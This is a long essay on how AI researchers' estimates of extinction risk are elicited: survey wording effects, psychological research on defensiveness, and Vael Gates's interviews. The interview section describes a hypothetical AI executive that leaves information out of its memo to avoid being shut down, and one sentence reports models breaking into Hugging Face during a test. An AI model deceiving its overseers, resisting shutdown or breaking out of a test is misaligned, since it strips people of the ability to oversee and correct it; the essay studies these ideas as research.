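Grace concludes that the median is at least 5 per cent across different wordings of the question. The table supports this conclusion but gives less support to more precise claims.

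Adding a time limit lowered the answers, as it should, since an event is less likely to happen within a century than to happen at all. Naming loss of control doubled the median, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The gap in the last column is only 4 points, which could be chance with groups of this size, but the medians differed in the same way in 2022, with even smaller groups. Psychologists have found the same pattern on other topics. A specific story is easier to picture than a general category, and people may mistake that ease for likelihood.

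The first row is even odder, because its question should draw the highest answers. "Extremely bad" is a broader description than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that HLMI will exist. Yet the mean was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the general version of the direct question. The format may explain this. Someone answering a single question can write 50 without considering other outcomes, whereas someone dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes has to take those 50 points from the good and neutral ones. This would lower the high answers, and therefore the mean, without changing the median, which is what happened.

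Because people favour round numbers, the median can also jump when opinion changes only slightly. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across the three direct versions together, the share giving 10 per cent or more rose from about 47 to 51 per cent. Many people answer 5 or 10 and few answer anything in between, so a shift of a few percentage points in the share giving 10 or more was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. The share at or above a fixed threshold is a better guide to how opinion is moving.

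### Extinction and everything next to it

Newspapers usually shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". Grace lists this among the survey's weaknesses. Her team joined the two to cover any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. If a respondent answers 10 per cent, nobody knows how much of that is the chance of everyone dying. She suspects the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other risks and because, in her experience, AI researchers more often express concern about outcomes other than extinction.

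A survey could ask first for the probability of extinction and then, separately, for the probability of permanent disempowerment without extinction. This would add one question, but it would show whether the two outcomes bring different causes to mind, as Grace thinks they might. For example, a respondent may associate extinction with a runaway machine and disempowerment with a dictator.

The threshold for a catastrophe matters at least as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international experts from late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if things carry on as usual. Either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Without that definition, the result looks far more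 alarming than ESPAI's. The two surveys don't contradict each other, but a reader who sees "catastrophe" in both headlines could easily think they do.

Sometimes the wording changes when the answers are reported. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A commenter in a discussion of it says the institute corrected a published result that it had reported as a probability, although the panellists had only predicted what other panellists would say.

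### Tasks, jobs and dates

The largest wording effect in ESPAI concerns dates. The survey defines HLMI as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as arriving when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time.

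The next table shows the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each a 50 per cent chance of happening. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio.

| Round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Changing "task" to "occupation" moves the forecast by 56 years, while the HLMI forecast moved by 19 years over eight years of rapid progress. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the wording has this effect, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants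 and AI researchers will be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. If forced to choose, I would bet on the second difference, because someone who has just pictured the hardest case will presumably give a later date.

A team could check by putting the same run of occupations in front of the HLMI question for half the sample.

The answer format also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half give the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In 2023, the first group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. A list of dates that runs to 40 years may suggest to respondents that 40 years is a reasonable timescale, although no one has shown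 that this causes the difference.

ESPAI asks the question both ways and combines the results. This makes comparisons between rounds fairer, since every round mixes the same two formats, though it doesn't make the average itself correct. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so the estimate fell between those rounds whichever 2023 wording is used. The claim that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than they did is therefore well supported, but a specific date such as 2042 needs to be reported with the question that produced it.

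### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest recorded effect comes from an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues summarise. The participants were college graduates without special expertise. Some saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of participants asked in the usual way. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

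If AI researchers reacted like this, the ESPAI medians would mean very little. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they do. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents write 10 or 50, which are unlikely to be attempts at tiny numbers too. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. People who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines have had time to come across other rare events, yet their estimates are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

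Her first two points are convincing if respondents have a definite small number in mind and merely report it badly. They are less convincing if respondents have only a feeling that the outcome is unlikely, which they express as "5" on a percentage scale and "1 in a million" after reading a page about lightning. Her last point may also be explained by worried people thinking about AI risk more.

Neither format is obviously unbiased. Lightning deaths are frequent enough to count, and listing them next to AI suggests to respondents that the probabilities should be similar. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which of them changed the answers. A better version would split AI researchers into four groups, to test percentages and odds each with and without examples, and the examples would range from very rare events to fairly common ones. Until someone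 does this, the effect is a good reason not to treat a reported 5 per cent as a measurement, but it is weak grounds for replacing that figure with one in a million.

### Undefined terms and built-in assumptions

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AGI "is inevitable"; 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined because its meaning is disputed, and warned readers about this. The result indicates researchers' general attitude towards AGI, but two people who agreed may have been expecting very different machines.

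Defining a term in a question makes the answers clearer, but it also affects them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent said that such a system already exists. ESPAI's respondents, by contrast, gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2042. They answered almost two years earlier, and developments since then may explain some of the difference, but the Cybernews definition also sets a far lower bar than HLMI, which must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

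Words such as "plausible" and "risk" are just as open to interpretation. In the same survey, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent could sincerely choose that answer, since a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone is a major risk, and so could someone who puts it at 60 per cent. Verbal scales are easier to answer than numerical ones, but they hide the disagreement that a survey about p(doom) is meant to measure.

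Some changes of wording don't affect the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much priority society should give to "AI safety research". They defined the term with four examples for half the respondents and added a fifth, about bias in AI, for the other half. The extra example made no difference to how many wanted the research to get more priority.

A question can also contain an assumption, which was one of Dietterich's complaints about ESPAI. The question about the long-run effects of HLMI does assume that HLMI will exist, though it states openly that this is only for the sake of the question. This is a reasonable way to ask, since people often discuss the consequences of things they don't expect. But the answer can mislead readers if someone reports it without the condition.

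Suppose a sceptic gives HLMI a 20 per cent chance of ever existing, and gives an extremely bad outcome a 10 per cent chance if it does. He enters 10. If AI short of HLMI poses no such danger, his actual estimate is

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

Asking for both numbers would let him express his doubt in the number it applies to. ESPAI does something similar by letting respondents answer "never" to its questions about dates. The team keeps those answers and enters them as 100 million years.

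### What comes before the question

Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. A page about deepfakes and inequality might make extinction seem far-fetched, or it might get respondents used to imagining harm and raise their estimates. Data from ESPAI could show which happens. According to Grace, half of the respondents in 2023 rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She says this to show that the survey is not all about extinction, and doesn't report whether the two halves answered differently. No published result seems to settle the question. The anonymised answers are online, so someone could probably check in an afternoon.

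The order of the questions also slightly weakens her argument that the agreement between the four questions in the first table is a sign of stable opinions. Everyone had already given a number for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" before they reached the direct question at the end. A person who wrote 5 earlier has a reason to write 5 again, if only to avoid looking inconsistent. Asking a random group the direct question first would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

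The London survey could have a similar problem. Besides the open question, it gave researchers a list of possible harms, and they most often ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If the list came first, researchers may have repeated its wording in some of their free-text answers.

### Letting people say that they cannot say

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* sums up the answers. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make an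 estimate.

A survey that accepts only numbers can't identify the third group. Nobody could skip ESPAI's question on the long-run effects of HLMI, so some respondents who wrote 5 may have meant that they had no idea. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for this, arguing that asking researchers for predictions hides their uncertainty. This objection is partly fair, but ESPAI's published results show a very wide range of opinion, and an open question about worries doesn't show how sure anyone is either.

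The usual argument against offering "cannot say" is that people will use it to avoid thinking. Researchers may be less prone to this than the public. When the London team asked whether companies should be free to train AI on any public text or images, 5 per cent of researchers answered "don't know", against 25 per cent in a British public survey. But that question was about policy, and many people with a firm view on copyright would hesitate to answer one about human extinction.

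How a team handles "cannot say" answers can change the headline result. Suppose 20 of 50 respondents choose "cannot say", and 16 of the other 30 put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The median among those who gave a number is then at least 10 per cent, but the 16 are only 32 per cent of all respondents. Both figures are correct, and a report should include both. It would be wrong to count the 20 as believing the risk is close to zero, since they gave no estimate.

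A follow-up question can recover some information from people who refuse to choose between 2 and 20 per cent. They may still be willing to say whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000. If they decline that as well, it would be useful to know whether they think nobody can estimate the risk or only that they can't.

### Listening to people as they answer

Survey designers can catch many misunderstandings before sending out a survey by trying it on test respondents. The testers say aloud what they think each question means and how they are arriving at an answer, while the designer mostly listens. If a tester reads "disempowerment" and starts talking about unemployment, the designer learns that the word needs explaining, which they could not have learned from the tester's numerical answer alone. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions for 2023 this way, in interviews with AI researchers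 and students.

About 200 respondents to the 2023 survey still gave impossible answers, saying that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. Some of their answers added up to 100 per cent, probably because they thought they had to divide it among the three dates. Other respondents, asked for a number of years, typed a calendar year such as 2033. The team removed the impossible answers and converted the calendar years.

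These researchers work with probabilities for a living, so the questions must be harder than they look. But rewriting the questions would break the comparison with earlier rounds. The ESPAI team has even kept a mistake from an earlier round for this reason. The last fixed date for HLMI is 40 years ahead, while the other milestones use 50.

Asking testers to think aloud reveals misunderstandings, but not most framing effects. One tester may fully understand the question about tasks, and another the question about occupations, yet their answers may still differ by half a century. Detecting that effect requires randomly assigning respondents to one of the two versions. Colleagues and students who already take existential risk seriously are unlikely to notice the assumptions that annoyed Dietterich, so at least a few testers should be people who expect to dislike the survey.

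### Rewriting a pointed question

The question "Why do you keep building systems that could kill everyone?" presupposes that the systems could do so and that the person is building them, and it implies that the person should stop. More neutral questions can cover the same subject.

A survey could ask, "How likely do you think it is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? You can answer 0, or say that you cannot estimate it." This question names one event and one period, does not assign blame, and produces answers that a team can compare across people and years. But the answers don't include reasons, and they have all the problems with percentages described above. Because the question singles out extinction, respondents can also tell what the survey team is thinking about.

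The question "What, if anything, worries you about where AI research is heading?" lets respondents answer in their own terms, and "if anything" makes it easy to reply that nothing does. The team learns which worries come first, but not how likely people think they are. It also has to sort thousands of sentences into categories, and it can't tell why someone left out a risk. A respondent who doesn't mention extinction may have dismissed it or may have put it second.

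"Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and others think this is unrealistic. Which view is closer to yours, and why?" This question suits an interview better than a questionnaire. It presents both views as ones a competent colleague might hold, and asking "why" may bring out a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change the person's mind. But it pushes people to choose between two views, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably choose either. It also makes the two views sound equally common, which they may not be.

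All three leave out an implicit part of the original question, which is whether the work is acceptable. That needs a separate question, such as "Is there any AI research that you would refuse to do?"

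## Why people become defensive

A researcher who hears "Why do you keep building systems that could kill everyone?" may resent the pressure, start collecting counterarguments, or feel that the questioner doubts their competence or decency. If they have already defended their work in public, they may defend it again. Psychologists have studied all these reactions, mostly by giving students or members of the public a message meant to change their minds.

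Defensiveness is hard to distinguish from good judgement. A scientist who objects to a weak argument is doing what scientists should do. Many of the experiments measure only how far people moved towards the message, so they count people who reject it for good reasons as resistant.

### Resentment of pressure

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, for instance by rejecting whatever someone is pressing on them. Psychologists call this reactance. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, the idea has flourished in social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research.

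A question can also put this kind of pressure on people. "Surely you agree that the laboratories should stop?" leaves only one comfortable answer. A researcher who notices this may get annoyed, think of reasons to say no, and give a lower estimate of the risk than they would have given if asked neutrally.

Not all early tests supported the theory. *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974) reports two experiments modelled on one that Brehm and a colleague published in 1968. Eyres's main analysis did not support their prediction that people pressed to adopt a position would move away from it.

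The later evidence is more consistent, but the effects are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Forceful wording produced more reactance than mild wording, with a correlation of 0.20, so the wording accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Forceful wording also produced more anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23), and so were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18).

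Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. The estimate is about −0.05 through anger (0.21 × −0.23) and about −0.03 through negative thoughts, which is small even when added together. It is rough because the second step is only an association. People who disagreed with the message from the start may have been both angrier and harder to persuade.

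These studies also differ from a conversation about AI. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies with 10,658 participants and found results broadly in line with the theory, though they varied a lot between studies. All 35 were about personal health, such as smoking and drinking, according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Telling a smoker to quit is a bit like telling a researcher to stop a line of work, but much less like asking that researcher for a probability.

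*Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025) reports a web experiment about giving advice, with 955 participants. It studied people who receive a request, which is closer to an expert's position in an interview. When a request was not explicit, prospective advisers felt a greater threat to their freedom if they thought the underlying problem had been controllable, and those who felt more reactance gave worse advice. A vague request can therefore still make people defensive.

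Reminding people that they are free to refuse seems to make them more likely to agree, at least to small favours. *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, a preprint, covers 52 studies in which someone asked for something such as bus fare and added words like "but you are free to refuse". Adding these words increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, and it worked better face to face. This is one more reason for survey teams to let respondents skip the question about extinction, though it doesn't show that people become more open to an argument.

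### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

People also resist when they know in advance that someone intends to change their mind. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in 1979 by telling college students about a new university policy that would take effect either soon or years later. They warned some students that a persuasive message was coming, then gave everyone the message and measured their attitudes.

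In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) calculated the warning's effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with negative values for resistance. Among the 41 students the policy would affect soon, *d* was −1.32, which is very large. Among the 75 it would affect only years later, *d* was −0.17, too small to distinguish from chance.

Across 17 studies of this kind, the average effect was −0.38, which means the average warned participant ended up less persuaded than about 65 per cent of the unwarned. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people's immediate lives, the effect was −0.92 on topics that mattered and −0.01 on the others. If that pattern holds generally, AI researchers should be among the audiences most resistant to a warning about AI, since their careers depend on the subject.

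But the −0.92 is less reliable than it looks. The two largest effects behind it, −2.31 and −2.70, come from experiments with only 10 and 20 people per group. In another of the six, people showed more resistance on the less important topic. When Wood and Quinn compared studies that had not themselves varied the topic's importance, the difference was only 0.14 (−0.37 against −0.23).

The evidence on how the resistance arises is more useful in practice. Participants who had to do an unrelated task after the warning no longer resisted, which suggests that the others had used the time to think of counterarguments. On topics that mattered to people, a gap of two to ten minutes between warning and message increased resistance by about a third of a standard deviation. Warnings that announced an intention to persuade had no clearly different effect from those that only named the topic and the speaker's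 position. Wood and Quinn consider this evidence against reactance as the explanation, because an open attempt to change people's minds should threaten their freedom most.

That last result is reassuring for anyone organising a discussion of AI risk. Researchers who know the topic and the organiser's view have already had an effective warning, so the organiser probably loses little by also admitting to hoping that some will change their minds. A warning also doesn't make the argument useless, since people who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message than people who received neither.

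More worryingly, Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength of the arguments affected how much warned people resisted. If these people were only being careful, they should have resisted weak arguments more than strong ones. But the analysis covered so few studies that it could easily have missed such a difference.

Asking consumers whether they intend to buy something can also change what they later do, even when they don't see the question as persuasion. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) found that people who saw a persuasive purpose behind the question adjusted their behaviour to correct for it, if they had enough mental capacity to spare. A researcher who suspects that a survey team wants a high p(doom) might similarly give a lower estimate than they believe. The published number would then include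 a correction for a motive the team may not have had.

### Threats to self-image

A question can also threaten how people see themselves, and they may respond by appearing to agree. In 1965 William McGuire and Susan Millman warned participants about coming messages on general topics, such as how hard it would be to cure cancer. Those who expected a persuasive message shifted their views slightly towards it before hearing it (*d* = 0.24, though the estimate is compatible with no effect). Once everyone had heard the message, warned and unwarned participants held the same views. McGuire and Millman proposed that people who expect to lose an argument feel less gullible if they seem to have agreed all along.

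Wood and Quinn found the same pattern in 20 studies, with an average shift of 0.37 towards the message people were about to hear. The shift was much larger when people expected to hear from an expert (0.71) than from someone like themselves (−0.04), and it mostly disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. An audience that agrees with Hinton before he speaks has therefore not necessarily changed its mind. On topics that affected their own lives, however, people shifted away from the message, so AI researchers may be more likely to hold firmly to their existing views where outsiders would agree with the speaker.

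A pointed question can imply that a researcher's years of work have been reckless, which is a more serious threat than looking gullible. Psychologists have proposed a remedy called self-affirmation, in which people first write about a value that matters to them, such as family or honesty. This reminds them that their worth doesn't rest on one issue, which should make unwelcome information easier to take in. The benefit seems small. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health research, Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation made people only slightly more accepting of a message (*d* = 0.17). Asking a professor to write about family before an interview on AI would also look odd and might cause suspicion, so it is simpler to leave blame out of the question.

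### Having to justify an opinion

Employers, colleagues and strangers online can challenge much of what an AI researcher says about risk. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Accountability can make people more thoughtful or more defensive, and the effect seems to depend largely on when the expectation arises and what they know about their audience.

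The clearest evidence comes from Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 participants at the University of California about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to be anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, on tape. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's views, while the rest heard that the person was either liberal or conservative.

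Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each policy before rating it, and the other half rated the policies first. Those who expected a discussion had to sign their names, and at least those who wrote first knew that their partner would see their ratings. The written thoughts were confidential in every group, so participants had little reason to make them look good.

Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric got a 1. Someone who also worried that some crimes deserve it got a 3. A 5 required connecting such considerations, for example by saying when each should prevail.

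| Expected to justify views to | Complexity, thoughts written before the rating | Complexity, thoughts written after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to discuss an issue with a partner wrote the most complex thoughts when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their partner believed. They could not guess which answer would please, so they seem to have considered the objections that either side might raise, which Tetlock and colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism. Expecting a discussion had the opposite effect on people who had already given their ratings. They mostly wrote reasons why they were right, which the psychologists call bolstering.

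Bolstering appeared only when people had taken a position and expected to defend it. The top row shows that participants who had rated the policies but did not expect to defend their ratings thought about them no more simply than those who had not yet rated them.

Participants also adjusted their opinions to the audience. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80 if nobody would question them, 5.49 if they expected to meet a liberal and 4.37 if they expected to meet a conservative. This shift almost disappeared among people who gave their ratings before writing their thoughts, although Tetlock and colleagues had thought it might be an automatic reflex. Thinking about the issue first therefore seems to have helped people talk themselves towards the other person's view.

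The effects in this experiment were reliable but modest. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05, and a score of 3 required two distinct perspectives. More complex thinking also isn't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment couldn't test accuracy because questions about the death penalty have no established correct answers.

Other experiments support parts of the pattern. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a study by Tetlock that used evidence from a murder trial. Accountability made people treat the evidence more carefully only if they knew before seeing it that they would be held accountable. Tetlock and colleagues describe an older experiment in which decision makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

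The thesis *The social context of accountability* has less encouraging results. In it, 191 women rated how someone had performed in an interview. Those who had to answer to a supervisor, and had heard that the supervisor took a negative view, gave harsher and less accurate ratings. That fits the idea that people adjust to a known audience. But those who had to answer to a supervisor whose views they didn't know did not think in the more complex way the author had predicted.

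Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded, according to Hall (2015), that accountability can either weaken or strengthen biases. In an interview carried by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said more bluntly that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify anything they have already said or done.

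Asking "Why do you keep building systems that could kill everyone?" can make a researcher defensive for at least two reasons: it makes the questioner's view obvious, and it asks the researcher to justify past conduct. A researcher at a leading laboratory has also already taken a kind of public position by accepting the job. A question about something the person has not yet decided, such as which experiment would be most informative about loss of control, gives them less to defend.

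### When to ask for a p(doom)

Asking researchers for a probability before a discussion gives a cleaner measurement than asking afterwards. But if they announce their numbers to the room, they have committed themselves in front of people who may challenge them, and they may spend the rest of the meeting defending those numbers. Someone who said "2 per cent" at the start and now finds 5 per cent more plausible has to either admit in public to having been wrong or find a reason to stay at 2.

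The top row of the table suggests a way to reduce defensiveness. Each person can write down their first number privately and anonymously, and nobody should have to defend it later. After the discussion, they privately write down a second number. If the organisers need to match the two, participants can use a code they choose themselves, as Tetlock's participants did.

A team that wants the most considered estimate could tell researchers that they will be explaining their reasoning to a respected colleague whose views they don't know, give them ten minutes to write down considerations on both sides, and only then ask for a number. The colleague's views have to be unknown because time to think allowed Tetlock's participants to shift towards their audience's views when they knew them. Keeping those views unknown is hard in a field where many prominent people have published their estimates.

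Considered estimates could also have their own bias. Tetlock and colleagues describe how people facing an unknown audience arrive at balanced, middle positions. A middle position on the death penalty is moderate, but the middle of a probability scale is 50 per cent, an extremely high estimate of extinction risk. No study seems to have checked whether thinking about both sides raises people's p(doom) in this way. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of respondents for their reasons before their estimate, and the other half for their estimate first.

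Announcing an estimate can also make people defensive about it. If people who write their first estimate privately change it more after a discussion than people who announce it, then experts' opinions seem stable partly because experts have stated them publicly, rather than because they are sure of them.

### Stronger claims about backfire and moderation

Corrections rarely seem to backfire, although some people worry that a clumsy challenge will leave the listener more opposed than before. The best-known evidence for such a backfire effect comes from *When Corrections Fail*, by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010). In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) then tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 participants and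 found almost no sign of backfire. Participants generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts conflicted with their politics.

Research on climate change suggests the same. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change had a small positive effect on attitudes overall. Some earlier studies had suggested that these messages provoke reactance in conservatives. People can be annoyed by a message and still be persuaded by it, so a researcher who complains about a question may still be thinking about it.

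The evidence is also weak for the popular technique of asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work in order to moderate their views. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that people who did this realised how little they understood and took more moderate positions. In a conversation about AI, someone could ask LeCun to explain in detail how people would keep control of a superhuman system, or ask Hubinger exactly how one would take over. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments, people again reported understanding the policies less well afterwards, but their positions became no more moderate. In the same replications, asking people to justify beliefs they already held strengthened those beliefs. This is some evidence that defending an opinion makes people hold it more firmly, and it fits the bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues found.

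Asking for a detailed explanation may still be worthwhile, because it can reveal where two researchers' models of the risk differ even if it changes neither person's mind.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of the experiments described here involved asking scientists about the risks of their own field. Most also tested responses to messages rather than questions, and measured attitudes rather than probability estimates. Applying their results to an AI researcher's answer about extinction requires assuming that these three quite large differences don't matter.

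Scientists could be more or less defensive than students. They are used to hearing criticism of their work and may take a hostile question more calmly, but they also have more to lose, in money and reputation, and know more counterarguments. *Do the Right Thing*, the closest study to the case of experts at work, is an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement between people from different departments of an agency, who answer to different colleagues. Having to justify themselves can push such people towards their own department's way of making decisions, which makes it harder for a mixed group to agree. Something similar could happen when machine learning engineers and AI safety researchers each expect to report back to their own side, but a simulated advertising meeting is weak evidence for that.

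Uncomfortable questions can also be worth asking. In Tetlock's experiment, participants who expected to justify themselves were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale) but also liked the experiment more (4.16 against 3.37), so discomfort doesn't always put people off. Questions that nobody could object to may not reveal what people disagree about, and a journalist or a parliamentary committee sometimes has good reason to ask people to defend what they have done.

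Pointed questions could plausibly make researchers defensive, and studies of other people and other topics give this moderate support. The risk is greatest when a researcher has already taken a public position and must defend it to someone whose opinion is obvious, as in a televised debate or an argument on social media. It is lower in anonymous questionnaires, where respondents don't have to justify their answers to anyone, although a loaded question still biases the answers. There is very little evidence that one badly worded question will turn an undecided researcher into an opponent.

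## Interviews and one-to-one conversations

Interviews are better than surveys for finding out why researchers hold a view, but worse for finding out how many hold it. Someone who objects to a survey question can only answer it anyway, skip it or abandon the survey. An interviewer can hear the objection, explain what the question meant and ask what is wrong with it. But researchers will often guess what the interviewer believes, which can influence their answers.

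### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the website that collects the results, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The conversations were on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the researchers.

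The invitation described a study of how active AI researchers see AI and the future of their field. It gave example questions, including one about the largest benefits and risks of AI, but did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the people invited from the two conferences agreed to talk, a lower rate than ESPAI's. The people emailed were drawn at random, but they chose whether to reply. Gates thought the sample leaned towards sociable people who had time, liked discussing their work or wanted the money. It was also mostly young and male, with 87 men, 38 doctoral students and a median age of about 30.

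Gates first asked researchers about their own work, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates waited until after these questions to ask whether and when AI systems general enough to replace all current human jobs would exist. The researchers named their worries before hearing Gates's arguments, so the arguments could not have influenced those answers.

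Gates then presented two arguments about such systems. The first was the alignment problem. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers already find it hard to turn human values and intentions into something a machine can optimise. Gates asked people what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

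The other argument, about instrumental incentives, was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since a shutdown would keep it from achieving that goal. In Gates's example, people must approve the AI executive's plans based on a one-page memo. The system detects that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves some information out of the memo. It has no survival instinct and does this only to carry out its plans.

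Asking "What do you think of the argument?" lets a researcher assess somebody else's reasoning without defending their own work. But the question covers two claims, that AI systems will miss their designers' intentions and that this is dangerous. A researcher who accepts only the first can't give a simple answer.

### How many accepted the arguments

Gates and a colleague tagged the transcripts to sort the answers. They counted a researcher as accepting an argument if the researcher called it valid at any point in the conversation. Many researchers called the same argument valid and invalid at different moments.

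| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Called it both, at least | 18 | 15 |

Under Gates's rule, a majority accepted each argument. Under the opposite rule, where a single "invalid" counts as a rejection, at most 39 per cent accepted the alignment argument and 44 per cent the argument about incentives. Neither rule is wrong, so the safest summary is that the researchers disagreed with each other and some individuals gave mixed responses.

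The tags have other weaknesses. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the tagging. The tagging was not blinded, so what the taggers already knew about a researcher could have affected how they read an unclear answer. Gates did not check all the tags.

The researchers' objections are probably the most useful result, and they don't depend on the counting rule. Researchers objected to the alignment argument by saying that the problem would be solved during normal AI development, that people would test systems before releasing them, that designers would not choose such a badly specified goal, and that alignment need not be perfect. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. They responded to the argument about incentives mostly by saying that designers would avoid creating such incentives or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people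 considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

Several of these objections are predictions that designers will be careful, testers thorough and overseers alert. A survey that asks only for a p(doom) would miss these predictions. The evidence on them has also changed since 2022, when Gates's main example of a capable system was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which at least complicates the answer that testing will catch dangerous behaviour.

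### Did the interviews change anyone's mind?

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers asking permission to publish their transcripts. Gates also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two people replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect, and 12 (15 per cent) reported new actions.

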